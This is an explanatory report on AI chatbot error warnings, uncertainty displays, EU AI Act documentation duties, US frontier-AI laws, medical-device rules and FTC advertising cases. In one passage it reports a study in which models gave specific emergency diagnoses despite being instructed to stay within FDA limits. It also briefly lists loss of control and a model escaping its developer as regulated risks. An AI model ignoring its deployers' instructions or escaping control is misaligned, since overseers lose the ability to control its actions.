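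More detail didn't make people more careful. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty information, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe. Those who saw a score for each step did less checking of their own. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The displays differed both in design and in how they calculated uncertainty, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the differences in results. Villavicencio and colleagues also chose to keep the models' typical overconfidence, so a display with better calibrated scores might work better.

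In theory, users could learn from experience which signals to trust, but only if they find out which answers were wrong. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested several indicators of whether a chatbot's answer was factual. After participants learned whether the answer was right, their willingness to use the chatbot again averaged 3.58 for correct answers and 1.76 for incorrect ones, and the type of indicator made no detectable difference. Outside an experiment, nobody tells users the right answer afterwards, so they may never discover a mistake.

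### What users ask for

Users say they want signals of this kind more than almost anything else. Smith and colleagues asked people to rate the importance of 13 kinds of information about an AI tool and to say whether their tool provided each one. They rescaled the importance ratings to 0–100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the information was available. The average gap was 35 points for users and 17 for builders. For labels showing the AI's confidence in its answer, the users' gap was 55 points.

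These gaps are useful for comparing groups, but a gap has no clear meaning by itself because it subtracts a percentage from a rating. The gaps also reflect what people have noticed, so some of the information may exist in a settings menu or help page that users never open, though that would still be a failure to inform them. Only 28% of users said that current practices met their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders.

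The information people want also depends on the task. The survey showed users a question about the location of the magnetic north pole, then one about a headache that had lasted four hours, and asked which kinds of information would be most useful. The share who put limits on use among their top three rose from 12% for the first question to 44% for the second. Part of the rise may come from the wording of the options. The statement of limits for the headache was advice to consult a medical professional, while the one for the north pole was a warning not to rely on the system for "final academic claims", which few users were likely to make.

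Even in the health scenario, more people chose sources (74%) and an explanation of the answer (66%) than limits. Both can help users check an answer, whereas knowing the limits mainly helps them decide whether to ask. Some users also want to know what standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people and found overwhelming support for openness about these instructions, which are called system prompts.

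Surveys like these are a good guide to what users feel they lack, but they can't show what would help them. Users asked for confidence labels, for example, but in the experiment with medical questions, uncertainty displays didn't reliably improve accuracy and could discourage checking.

### Turning a vague warning into a useful one

The warning "AI can make mistakes. Check important information" applies to every chatbot and every task. A more useful notice states the task, the known failure and its rate, whom it affects, how to check for it, and when not to use the tool.

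Suppose a company offers a health assistant built on GPT-4o and finds that it behaves as the model did in the test with 227 patients' questions. (GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, so the figures only illustrate the method.) The company could write:

| Part of the notice | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Deciding how soon to get medical help |
| Known failure and its rate | The assistant often advises seeing a doctor without saying that it is urgent. In a test with 40 serious cases, it left out the urgency at least 19 times. |
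| Who is affected | Anyone with new symptoms that a doctor hasn't seen |
| How to check | Call a medical advice line and describe your symptoms. Don't just ask the assistant if it is sure. |
| When not to use it | If you have chest pain, trouble breathing or sudden weakness on one side, call an ambulance first. |

The second row takes the most care to write. Nineteen failures in only 40 cases are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about a third to nearly two-thirds. The raters' "high urgency" category also included cases that needed a timely visit but not necessarily an immediate one, so a doctor should review the 19 before the company calls them failures. The company also has to run the test on its own product, then repeat it and update the notice whenever it changes the model.

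The finished notice is still too long for someone in pain. Zhou, Tu and colleagues suggest short cues tied to the task, followed by an optional explanation. Here the cue could be "Chest pain? Call an ambulance now. This assistant can miss emergencies." A link could lead to the test result and other details.

One of the stories that Smith and colleagues used in a focus group shows the difference this could make. Maria has had chest pain for fifteen minutes, and a chatbot tells her to rest and monitor it. She is having a heart attack, and survives only because her son, a nurse, drives her to hospital. A warning that AI can make mistakes would have given her a reason to doubt the answer, but she would still not have known what to do. She would have learned that from the cue before reading the answer.

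The company can't assume that the cue works just because it is specific. It should show the assistant to people with and without the cue, using both serious and minor cases, and record what level of care they choose. A good notice gets more people with serious symptoms to seek urgent help without sending everyone with a cold to hospital. If the failure is as common as in this example, the company should also fix the assistant, since even a good notice will miss some people. (Whether a notice reduces the company's liability is a separate question.)

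### Warnings by topic and general advice on checking

A company can write such notices for perhaps a few dozen tasks, but people use chatbots for far more. Zhou, Tu and colleagues point out that traditional risk communication assumes a limited set of actions with countable outcomes. A medicine leaflet can list side effects and their frequency because everyone takes the same tablet for much the same reasons, which isn't true of a chatbot.

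One response is to warn users only when a conversation reaches a topic with a known problem. This keeps the warning relevant, and the extra effect of the health-specific cards suggests that relevance helps. But software has to recognise the topic, and rare topics lead to many false alarms. Suppose 1 in 100 conversations involves urgent symptoms, and the software detects 90% of these but also reacts to 5% of all other conversations. Out of 10,000 conversations, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 495, so about 85% of the warnings are unnecessary. Users would soon learn to ignore them. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would reduce the unnecessary warnings to about 50, so most warnings would be justified.

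Topic warnings also cover only the problems that somebody has found. A tenant who asks in Amharic about a dispute and sees no warning can't tell whether the tool handles such questions well or its problems haven't been found. A gap in a model card leaves the same doubt. A tenant who has seen warnings on other topics may take the lack of one here as reassurance.

General advice to check the tool's output applies to every use, including those the developer never thought of, but the evidence that it works is mixed. The reminder to verify helped people with LSAT questions, but a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that a short lesson in AI literacy didn't reduce over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. The comments on the risk cards also suggest that "Verify important information" is of little use to people who don't know how to verify it.

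Advice organised by the kind of output might be easier to follow. A chatbot could tell people to find a quotation in its source, redo a calculation in a spreadsheet, and test a program on a case whose answer they already know. These checks apply to many topics, and the list can be short. No experiment described here has tested such a list, so a developer would have to test whether people use it.

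The two approaches suit different problems, and a developer can combine them. Topic warnings are worth adding for failures that are serious, measured and easy to recognise from the conversation, such as missed emergencies. General advice has to cover the rest, including what to do when a check isn't possible. The tenant could ask a housing adviser who reads Amharic to look at the chatbot's answer. If no such adviser is available and the tenant could lose their home because of a mistake, they shouldn't act on the answer.

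## Legal duties to evaluate and document

Developers mostly publish system cards and warnings voluntarily, but some laws now require evaluation and documentation. The most detailed requirements are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and what developers must provide depends on who receives the information.

The duties fall on a model's "provider", the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. They also apply to providers based outside the EU. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, images or video.

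### What authorities can request

Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation that covers the model's testing and "the results of its evaluation". Providers must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. National authorities can obtain it through the AI Office.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* sets out the minimum contents. Every provider must describe the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of product it can go into, its acceptable use policy, its design, its training data, and the computing and energy it used. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also describe their evaluation strategies, including the results, the metrics and how they looked for limitations.

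For other models, Article 53 mentions evaluation results, but neither it nor the annex specifies any tests. A provider that ran only two mathematics benchmarks could document those scores and arguably comply, without testing the model on health questions or in any language other than English.

### What downstream providers receive

Providers must also inform firms that want to build products on their models. According to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, these firms need to understand a model to integrate it and to meet their own legal obligations. *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, requires providers to give them information that enables "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Providers must supply this information without waiting for a request, though they can protect trade secrets.

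Annex XII of the EU AI Act lists what this information must include. Most of the items are practical, such as the model's intended tasks, licence, input formats and maximum input size. The list also covers the type and origin of the training data, but not evaluation results, error rates or known weaknesses. But Article 53 requires the information to include the listed items and also give recipients a good understanding of the model's limitations, so a provider that sends only the listed items may not have done enough. The Act doesn't specify how much more providers must send.

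Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model has systemic risk. In the Commission's view, a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Most firms that adapt a model for hospitals or law offices will therefore have no duties under Article 53 to the next firm in the supply chain. Veale and Quintais (2026), in *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, warn that the rules on open-source models and fine-tuning may create loopholes.

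### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that the model isn't capable enough to belong in the category. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the Act gives little further guidance on how to evaluate a model. One reason it gives for leaving out detailed rules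 is that evaluation methods change quickly, so the rules would soon be obsolete. But without them, the developer and the AI Office are left to argue over what counts as the state of the art.

These evaluations are meant to find large-scale dangers. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The drafters did not have everyday errors in mind, such as a chatbot giving a tenant the wrong notice period. The legal definition of systemic risk mentions public health, so bad medical advice repeated across millions of conversations could arguably count. However, the risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

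### What ordinary users are owed

Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says companies must also label deepfakes and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Providers of systems already on sale had until 2 December to add the marks. Model providers must also publish a summary of their training content.

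Users can't learn from any of this how often the tool is wrong, at which tasks or in which languages. The documentation that might help goes to authorities and downstream providers, who must respect its confidentiality. Users can report suspected infringements to the AI Office, but poor advice from a chatbot that identifies itself as an AI doesn't break the disclosure rule.

The Act comes closest to requiring a statement of ordinary performance in its rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those that hospitals use to triage emergency patients. Article 13 requires the instructions for these systems to state their accuracy and limitations. But the instructions are for the organisation deploying the system, and the rules don't apply yet.

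### The Model Documentation Form

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. In its transparency chapter, Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out three measures: signatories document each model, share the information with those entitled to it, and protect it from unintended changes. They also keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. A standard form covers the contents and marks who should receive each item. These are the fields closest to uses, evaluation and limits:

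| Subject | What the developer enters | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | The policy, or a statement that there is none | Authorities and downstream providers |
| Intended uses | Either the uses the developer intends or those it restricts, in about 200 words | Authorities and downstream providers |
| Suitable products | Either the kinds of product the model can go into or the kinds it shouldn't, in up to 300 words | Authorities and downstream providers |
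| Scope of the training and test data | Subjects, regions and languages, in about 200 words | Authorities only |
| Checks for bias in the training data | The methods used, in about 200 words | Authorities only |
| Evaluation code | Any that the developer makes available, and how to get it | AI Office and downstream providers |
| Evaluation results | No field | Nobody |
| Known limitations | No field | Nobody |

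A developer can choose to enter only "translation, customer support and data analysis" in the "intended uses" field. The developer doesn't have to mention the languages it never tested or the tasks the model does badly. A firm planning an advice service in Amharic would want to know which languages the data covered, but only the authorities receive that information.

Signatories also promise to give downstream providers, on request, any further information they need to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. This could be the most useful part of the chapter, but it helps only firms that know what to ask. A question like "What are the model's limitations?" invites a general answer. A firm would do better to name the task, users and languages, and ask for any test results and known failures.

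The form has no field for evaluation results, even though Article 53 explicitly requires providers to document them. A developer could therefore complete the whole form and still fail to comply with the Act. Oliver and Bommasani state that following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Veale and Quintais find "significant omissions and misstatements" in the code, some of which could put a company that relies on it at risk of breaking the law. The missing field matters most for models without systemic risk, because a separate chapter of the code covers the additional documentation for models with systemic risk.

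### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. It changed several rules related to the duties on general-purpose models but not the duties themselves, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* confirms for Articles 53 and 55.

The biggest change delayed the rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

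The amendments also strengthened Article 25, which covers firms that turn another company's AI system into a high-risk one. The original supplier will have to tell such a firm about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access, including for testing, unless the supplier has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Separately, the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its model must agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. Breaking either duty can lead to a fine. Both duties are subject to the delay because Article 25 is one of the high-risk rules.

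The code of practice remains voluntary. The Commission must publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate, but it can no longer formally approve the code through an implementing act.

The AI Office supervises most finished products whose maker also developed the model, such as ChatGPT. National authorities generally supervise products built on another firm's model, as well as AI in medical devices, even if the product's maker also developed the model.

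The duties on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now request documents, access models to evaluate them, order corrections, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Downstream providers also have a dedicated channel for reporting developers that break the rules, which could help when a developer does not answer their request for information.

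The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before the amendments passed, cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate. That report recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The amendments require the EU to give the office adequate resources but don't specify a number.

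### American rules on frontier models

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Several states regulate developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models, and the White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies. The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the state laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits.

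| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for the largest | Publish a safety framework (the largest developers), protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | 1 January 2027 |
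| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Meet similar duties and undergo annual independent audits | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Signed 29 September 2026; deadline 31 December 2026 |

A safety framework explains how a company will assess and control catastrophic risks. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve dangers such as biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. A chatbot that gives a thousand people slightly wrong advice about their medicines would not meet that definition, even if the total harm were considerable.

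SB 53 does require some information about ordinary use. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and the languages it supports. On these points, California's law gives the public more information than the EU's form does. But the model may not handle every supported language well, and the developer doesn't have to publish how accurate the model is in each.

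The White House accord is also mainly about how companies manage themselves. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor working to such standards will presumably check whether a company follows sound safety procedures rather than how well its chatbot summarises a lease. The commitments are voluntary, so a company could fail to keep them without breaking the law.

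Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems was aimed at discrimination in important decisions across many areas of life, such as who gets a job or a loan. It therefore dealt more with ordinary performance than the frontier laws do. In August 2025 the state postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while lawmakers kept debating changes, so developers should check the current text and start date before relying on descriptions of the 2024 version.

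### Should the law target models or uses?

Wang and colleagues argue that rules aimed at general-purpose models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". One model can write children's stories, draft contracts and fix software. Depending on the use, the main worry may be that a story doesn't suit a child's age, a contract cites invented cases, or the software has security holes. A rule for the whole model has to ignore these differences and rely on something all the uses share, such as the amount of computing used in training.

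The amount of computing a system uses is easy to measure but doesn't predict harm well. Wang and colleagues point out that a computing threshold could cover a harmless climate model and miss a bot that uses little computing but spreads misinformation. Developers can also redesign a product to avoid a technical rule. When the EU regulated crops altered with one genetic technique, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer.

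They would still allow technical rules as a last resort if rules on uses are impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the costs. Help with making biological weapons could meet these conditions, because acting after the harm would be too late. Much of Article 55 and the state frontier laws might therefore be acceptable on this view, but a duty to report a general "accuracy" score for every model would not.

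*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) adds a practical reason to focus on uses. Most countries have to govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can't license or tax. The paper cites Leicht's argument that these countries can achieve more by governing how organisations deploy the models.

Article 53 puts rules on models because developers know things about them that downstream firms don't. If the law makes a downstream firm responsible for a use but lets the developer withhold failures it has already found, the firm may be unable to comply.

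A duty to share information also avoids much of the criticism about shallowness, because the information can be as specific as the use requires. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for every use of a model, because fairness depends on the context, but that it is still possible to specify the process each party should follow.

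### A hospital buys a chatbot

Suppose a hospital in the EU wants a chatbot to tell patients recovering at home after surgery whether a new symptom can wait. It buys one from a software firm that built the chatbot on another company's model.

A rule about this use would require the firm or the hospital to test how often the chatbot tells a patient with a serious infection to wait, and whether it does worse with patients who write in a second language. Relins and Birks warn that general-purpose AI is sold on the promise that an organisation can adopt it without measuring the task, or perhaps even understanding it. A rule about the use would remove the temptation to skip that work. Rules on the model wouldn't produce evidence about the task, since a model could pass every test for weapons and cyberattacks and still miss infections.

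A downstream firm can assess at least some uses without the developer's help. The firm can write new cases, run them through the chatbot and have doctors mark the answers, even if the developer says nothing about how the model works.

But the developer's knowledge could make the test much better. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of the hospital's patients would mention taking a particular painkiller, and that the model overlooks infections in a quarter of those cases. If the firm tests 300 typical cases, it has about a 22% chance of seeing no such failure. If the developer has noticed this problem and discloses it, the firm can test 100 cases that mention the painkiller and would almost certainly find it. The firm also needs to know when the developer changes the model, because a change could make earlier results outdated.

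| What the hospital needs | Who can supply it | Position in the EU in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate with patients like its own | The firm or the hospital, by testing | The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet, though medical device law may already require clinical evidence |
| Failures the developer already knows about | The developer | The firm can ask for them under Article 53, but the hospital can't |
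| Notice that the model has changed | The developer | The developer must keep the firm's information up to date, but not the hospital's |

Article 53 protects only firms that integrate a model into a product, so it doesn't help the hospital directly. The software firm may also not be allowed to share everything it learns, because it has to respect the developer's trade secrets. The chatbot's intended purpose largely determines whether it is a medical device or a high-risk system.

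In this case, a rule about the use would do most to protect patients, alongside a narrow duty on the developer to disclose known failures, announce changes and allow testing. Wang and colleagues could probably accept that combination, since they agree that developers shouldn't be exempt from responsibility for harm further down the chain. The amended Article 25 comes close to this combination for high-risk systems, but won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, the hospital should write these duties into its contract with the firm and require the firm to obtain matching terms from the developer.

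## Stated purposes, advertising claims and unplanned uses

Product law usually starts from the use that a supplier states. The maker of a blood pressure monitor says what it measures and for whom, and the tests, instructions and warnings follow from that statement. If a chatbot's supplier states no particular purpose, testers have no definite use to test, and the product may escape rules written for a particular use. If the supplier says the chatbot can help with everything, no set of tests would cover that claim.

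### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Under the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation count as evidence of that purpose. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. In model cards, an out-of-scope use is one the supplier says the product isn't for.

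If a hospital buys a chatbot to draft letters to patients and a doctor asks it what dose to prescribe, that is misuse, but it is foreseeable because the chatbot accepts any question. It would still be foreseeable if the supplier listed advice on doses as out of scope, which might even show that the supplier had thought of it. Once the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems will have to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended purpose.

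### When US law treats software as a medical device

Medical advice is a good test of this scheme, because people often ask general-purpose chatbots for it and the law on medical products depends heavily on purpose. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion document for an advisory committee, says that a company can show this intent through its statements, the product's design or how it distributes the product.

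Congress has excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
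- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that advises the public can't meet the third condition. FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products. Software for emergencies fails the fourth condition even if only doctors use it, because they are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning.

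Whether these rules cover a chatbot that tells someone what to do about chest pain depends first on the maker's intent. In the 2024 document, FDA noted that developers generally don't intend foundation models (general-purpose models that other firms can adapt) as devices. A firm that builds a medical product on such a model may be making a device, and FDA focuses its oversight on products that give patients specific diagnoses or treatment recommendations. A general chatbot doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its developer presents it as a tool for many tasks but a patient can get specific advice from it within a minute.

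The FDA also recognised that a model's output can go beyond what its maker intended. A product meant to summarise a consultation might add a diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned. Such errors make it hard to tell where the intended use ends, and therefore which rules apply.

### FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The FDA returned to the subject in August 2026 with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asks for comments and doesn't propose policy. It suggests judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper doesn't settle which functions make software a device, so the position of general chatbots remains open.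 The FDA paper does say that a manufacturer building on another company's model has to evaluate the finished device, whatever the model's developer has already tested.

The paper also suggests a way to test products with a very broad purpose. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes it as a "competency-based approach", loosely inspired by how doctors qualify. A medical school can't test a student on every patient they will meet, so it tests a range of skills and infers how the student will do in practice. That inference is riskier for a chatbot, because exams for doctors are designed for human candidates. In the trial of medical self-assessment, a model's exam scores did little to predict how well people would do when using it. A competency test for chatbots would at least have to include patients using them.

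By early November, the FDA had received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Covington warns that formal policy could still be months or years away.

### The European rules

EU law on medical devices also relies on the manufacturer's intended purpose, as shown in the label, the instructions and any promotional material. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The main guidance, which isn't legally binding, is *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025) from the MDCG, a group representing the member states. LexBlog reports that the revision explicitly includes AI but applies the same criteria to it as to other software. A general-purpose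 model therefore isn't a device merely because it contains a lot of medical knowledge.

In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) considered a language model unlikely to be a medical device if its developer directs it only at general purposes and makes no medical claims. The model probably is a device if someone adapts it for a medical purpose or the developer claims that it can serve one.

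Some people would prefer a test based on what the software does. *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI*, by the Austrian law firm DORDA, argues that a chatbot that performs "even partially like a medical device" should be regulated as one. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which isn't a statement of the agency's policy, records that delegates at the February 2026 workshop wanted a product's actual functions and risks to determine whether it is regulated as a medical device. They also strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. They worried that a regulated product with strict safeguards would lose users to a general chatbot that answers anything.

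A test based only on function would classify nearly every capable chatbot as a medical device, even when the people using it are students or novelists. It would also be hard to apply. The delegates thought that "You have this disease" was medical advice but "You may have this disease" was not, because the second leaves the decision to the user. A frightened patient may not notice the difference. But under a test based only on stated purpose, a developer can avoid the medical rules by saying nothing about medicine, even if its product routinely answers medical questions.

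### A test of device-like advice

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 on preventive care and medical emergencies. They judged the answers against FDA's conditions for excluding software from regulation as a medical device. The models' answers on preventive care met the conditions. In emergencies, both models readily gave specific diagnoses or treatment advice of a kind that would not meet them, even though the researchers had instructed the models to comply.

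The study covers two old models and a small number of scenarios, so it can't show how often current chatbots do this. It also measured the type of advice, not its quality. A chatbot that tells someone to call an ambulance may be doing what a doctor would want. But the study shows that instructing a model to stay within a legal category is a weak safeguard. A supplier that relies on such an instruction to keep its product out of the device rules should test whether the model follows it.

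### How a feature or an advertisement changes the answer

The clearest illustration of the purpose test is in MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026), guidance on software that listens to consultations and writes them up. It describes two products with identical functions. Both summarise a conversation between a clinician and a patient, and the clinician checks the summary.

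| Product | What the manufacturer claims | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| First summariser | It helps with paperwork | No |
| Second summariser | It "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes" | Yes |

The software is the same, but the second manufacturer has promised a medical benefit and so has to meet the device rules. In a third example, the manufacturer says that its product only summarises, but adds a button for "generated insights", which can include diagnoses and treatments. The screen carries a warning that the feature isn't meant to replace traditional methods of diagnosis. MHRA still treats the product as a device because of what the feature offers.

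Consumer chatbots are moving towards this line. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which uses health data that people upload. Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclaimer rules out using it to diagnose or treat illness, which presents it as a wellness tool. Whether a regulator would accept that description depends on what the product does with the data and how OpenAI promotes it. The workshop delegates considered a similar case, a health coach called Nu whose maker planned to add explanations of users' own blood tests. They thought Nu would approach the line once it interpreted a person's results to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or its maker claimed that it did.

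A general chatbot could therefore become a medical device because the marketing team wrote "spots illnesses early" on a web page. Before releasing new features and advertisements, companies should have someone check whether they change the product's intended purpose, as well as whether they are accurate.

### Evidence for advertising claims

Advertising law applies whatever a product is for, so it covers products that medical device law does not. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim, express or implied, before they make it. If an advertisement refers to a particular level of proof, for example by saying "tests show", the advertiser must have at least that much. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on factors including the type of claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of testing and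 what experts in the field would expect. For health claims, the FTC generally expects competent and reliable scientific evidence. Britain's advertising code similarly requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence before publishing claims that consumers are likely to regard as objective.

Vague praise, known as puffery, needs no proof. "A delightful assistant" is puffery, while "98% accurate" isn't.

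In September 2024 the FTC brought a case against DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the complaint, the company had never tested whether the chatbot's output matched a human lawyer's work, and had not employed lawyers to check its quality. DoNotPay settled, and an order made final in February 2025 required it to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

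In April 2025, the FTC announced a case against Workado over an accuracy claim that went beyond the tested context. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, and that it was 53% accurate in independent tests on general text. The order, finalized in August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims about its detectors without reliable evidence.

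State authorities can bring similar cases. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose generative AI summarised patients' notes for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Texas alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in 100,000, a company would need to check about 300,000 independent summaries carefully and find no severe errors.

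All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. In December 2025 the FTC set aside another of its AI orders, against Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate customer reviews. It concluded that the original complaint didn't meet the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. The Rytr case was about the possibility that customers would use the tool to post fake reviews, not about a claim of how well it worked. The reversal therefore offers little reassurance to a company that advertises an unsupported accuracy figure, but it does suggest that the current FTC is reluctant to hold a supplier responsible merely because others could misuse its product.

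### "Expert-level", "reasons" and "works for any task"

Claims about general-purpose tools are often less precise than "98% accurate". What they require depends on how a reasonable customer would understand them.

| Claim | What a customer may understand | Evidence the supplier would need |
|---|---|---|
| "Expert-level medical answers" | It will advise me as well as a doctor would | A comparison with doctors on realistic conversations, including ones with ordinary users |
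| "Reasons through problems" | It works out answers, so I can trust it with unfamiliar problems | Results on new problems, with checks that it isn't relying on memory |
| "Works for any task" | It will do whatever I ask reasonably well | No test could show this |

"Expert-level" is the closest to DoNotPay's claim. A high score on a medical exam could support a statement that the model matched doctors on that exam, but the claim becomes much broader if the advertisement leaves out "on that exam." "Reasons" is more ambiguous. If a supplier means only that its model writes out intermediate steps, it can say so. If the advertisement suggests that these steps make the answers dependable, the supplier needs evidence of that too.

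The claim that a tool "works for any task" is literally false if there is any task it can't do. A company might defend the claim as puffery that nobody takes literally. That defence is plausible for a billboard slogan, but weaker if the claim appears on a page that lists diagnosing rashes and checking contracts as examples. A supplier could instead write "tested on 40 office tasks in six languages" and link to the results, which customers would probably find more useful.

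### When a user of a system becomes its provider

A buyer can also give a chatbot a purpose that its supplier never stated. The developer's first protection is its usage policy, a set of rules that customers accept to use the service. OpenAI's policy of October 2025, for example, forbids using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The developer can suspend customers who break such rules and cite the breach in court. But a usage policy is part of a contract, so it doesn't bind a regulator or a patient who never agreed to it.

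The AI Act moves some duties to whoever changes the purpose. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, points out that the downstream provider, not the model's developer, determines the finished system's intended use. A deployer, which uses the system professionally, normally has lighter duties than the system's provider. Under Article 25, however, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of these things:

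- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market (though a contract can allocate the duties differently);
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the hospital with the letter-writing chatbot starts using it to decide which emergency patients to see first. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so the hospital would become the provider and have to meet the testing and documentation requirements, though this rule won't apply to triage until December 2027. A patient who asks the same chatbot at home whether to go to hospital isn't a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. In that case no one takes over the provider's role, and the original developer can say that it never intended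 the chatbot for triage.

### Whether a developer could have foreseen the harm

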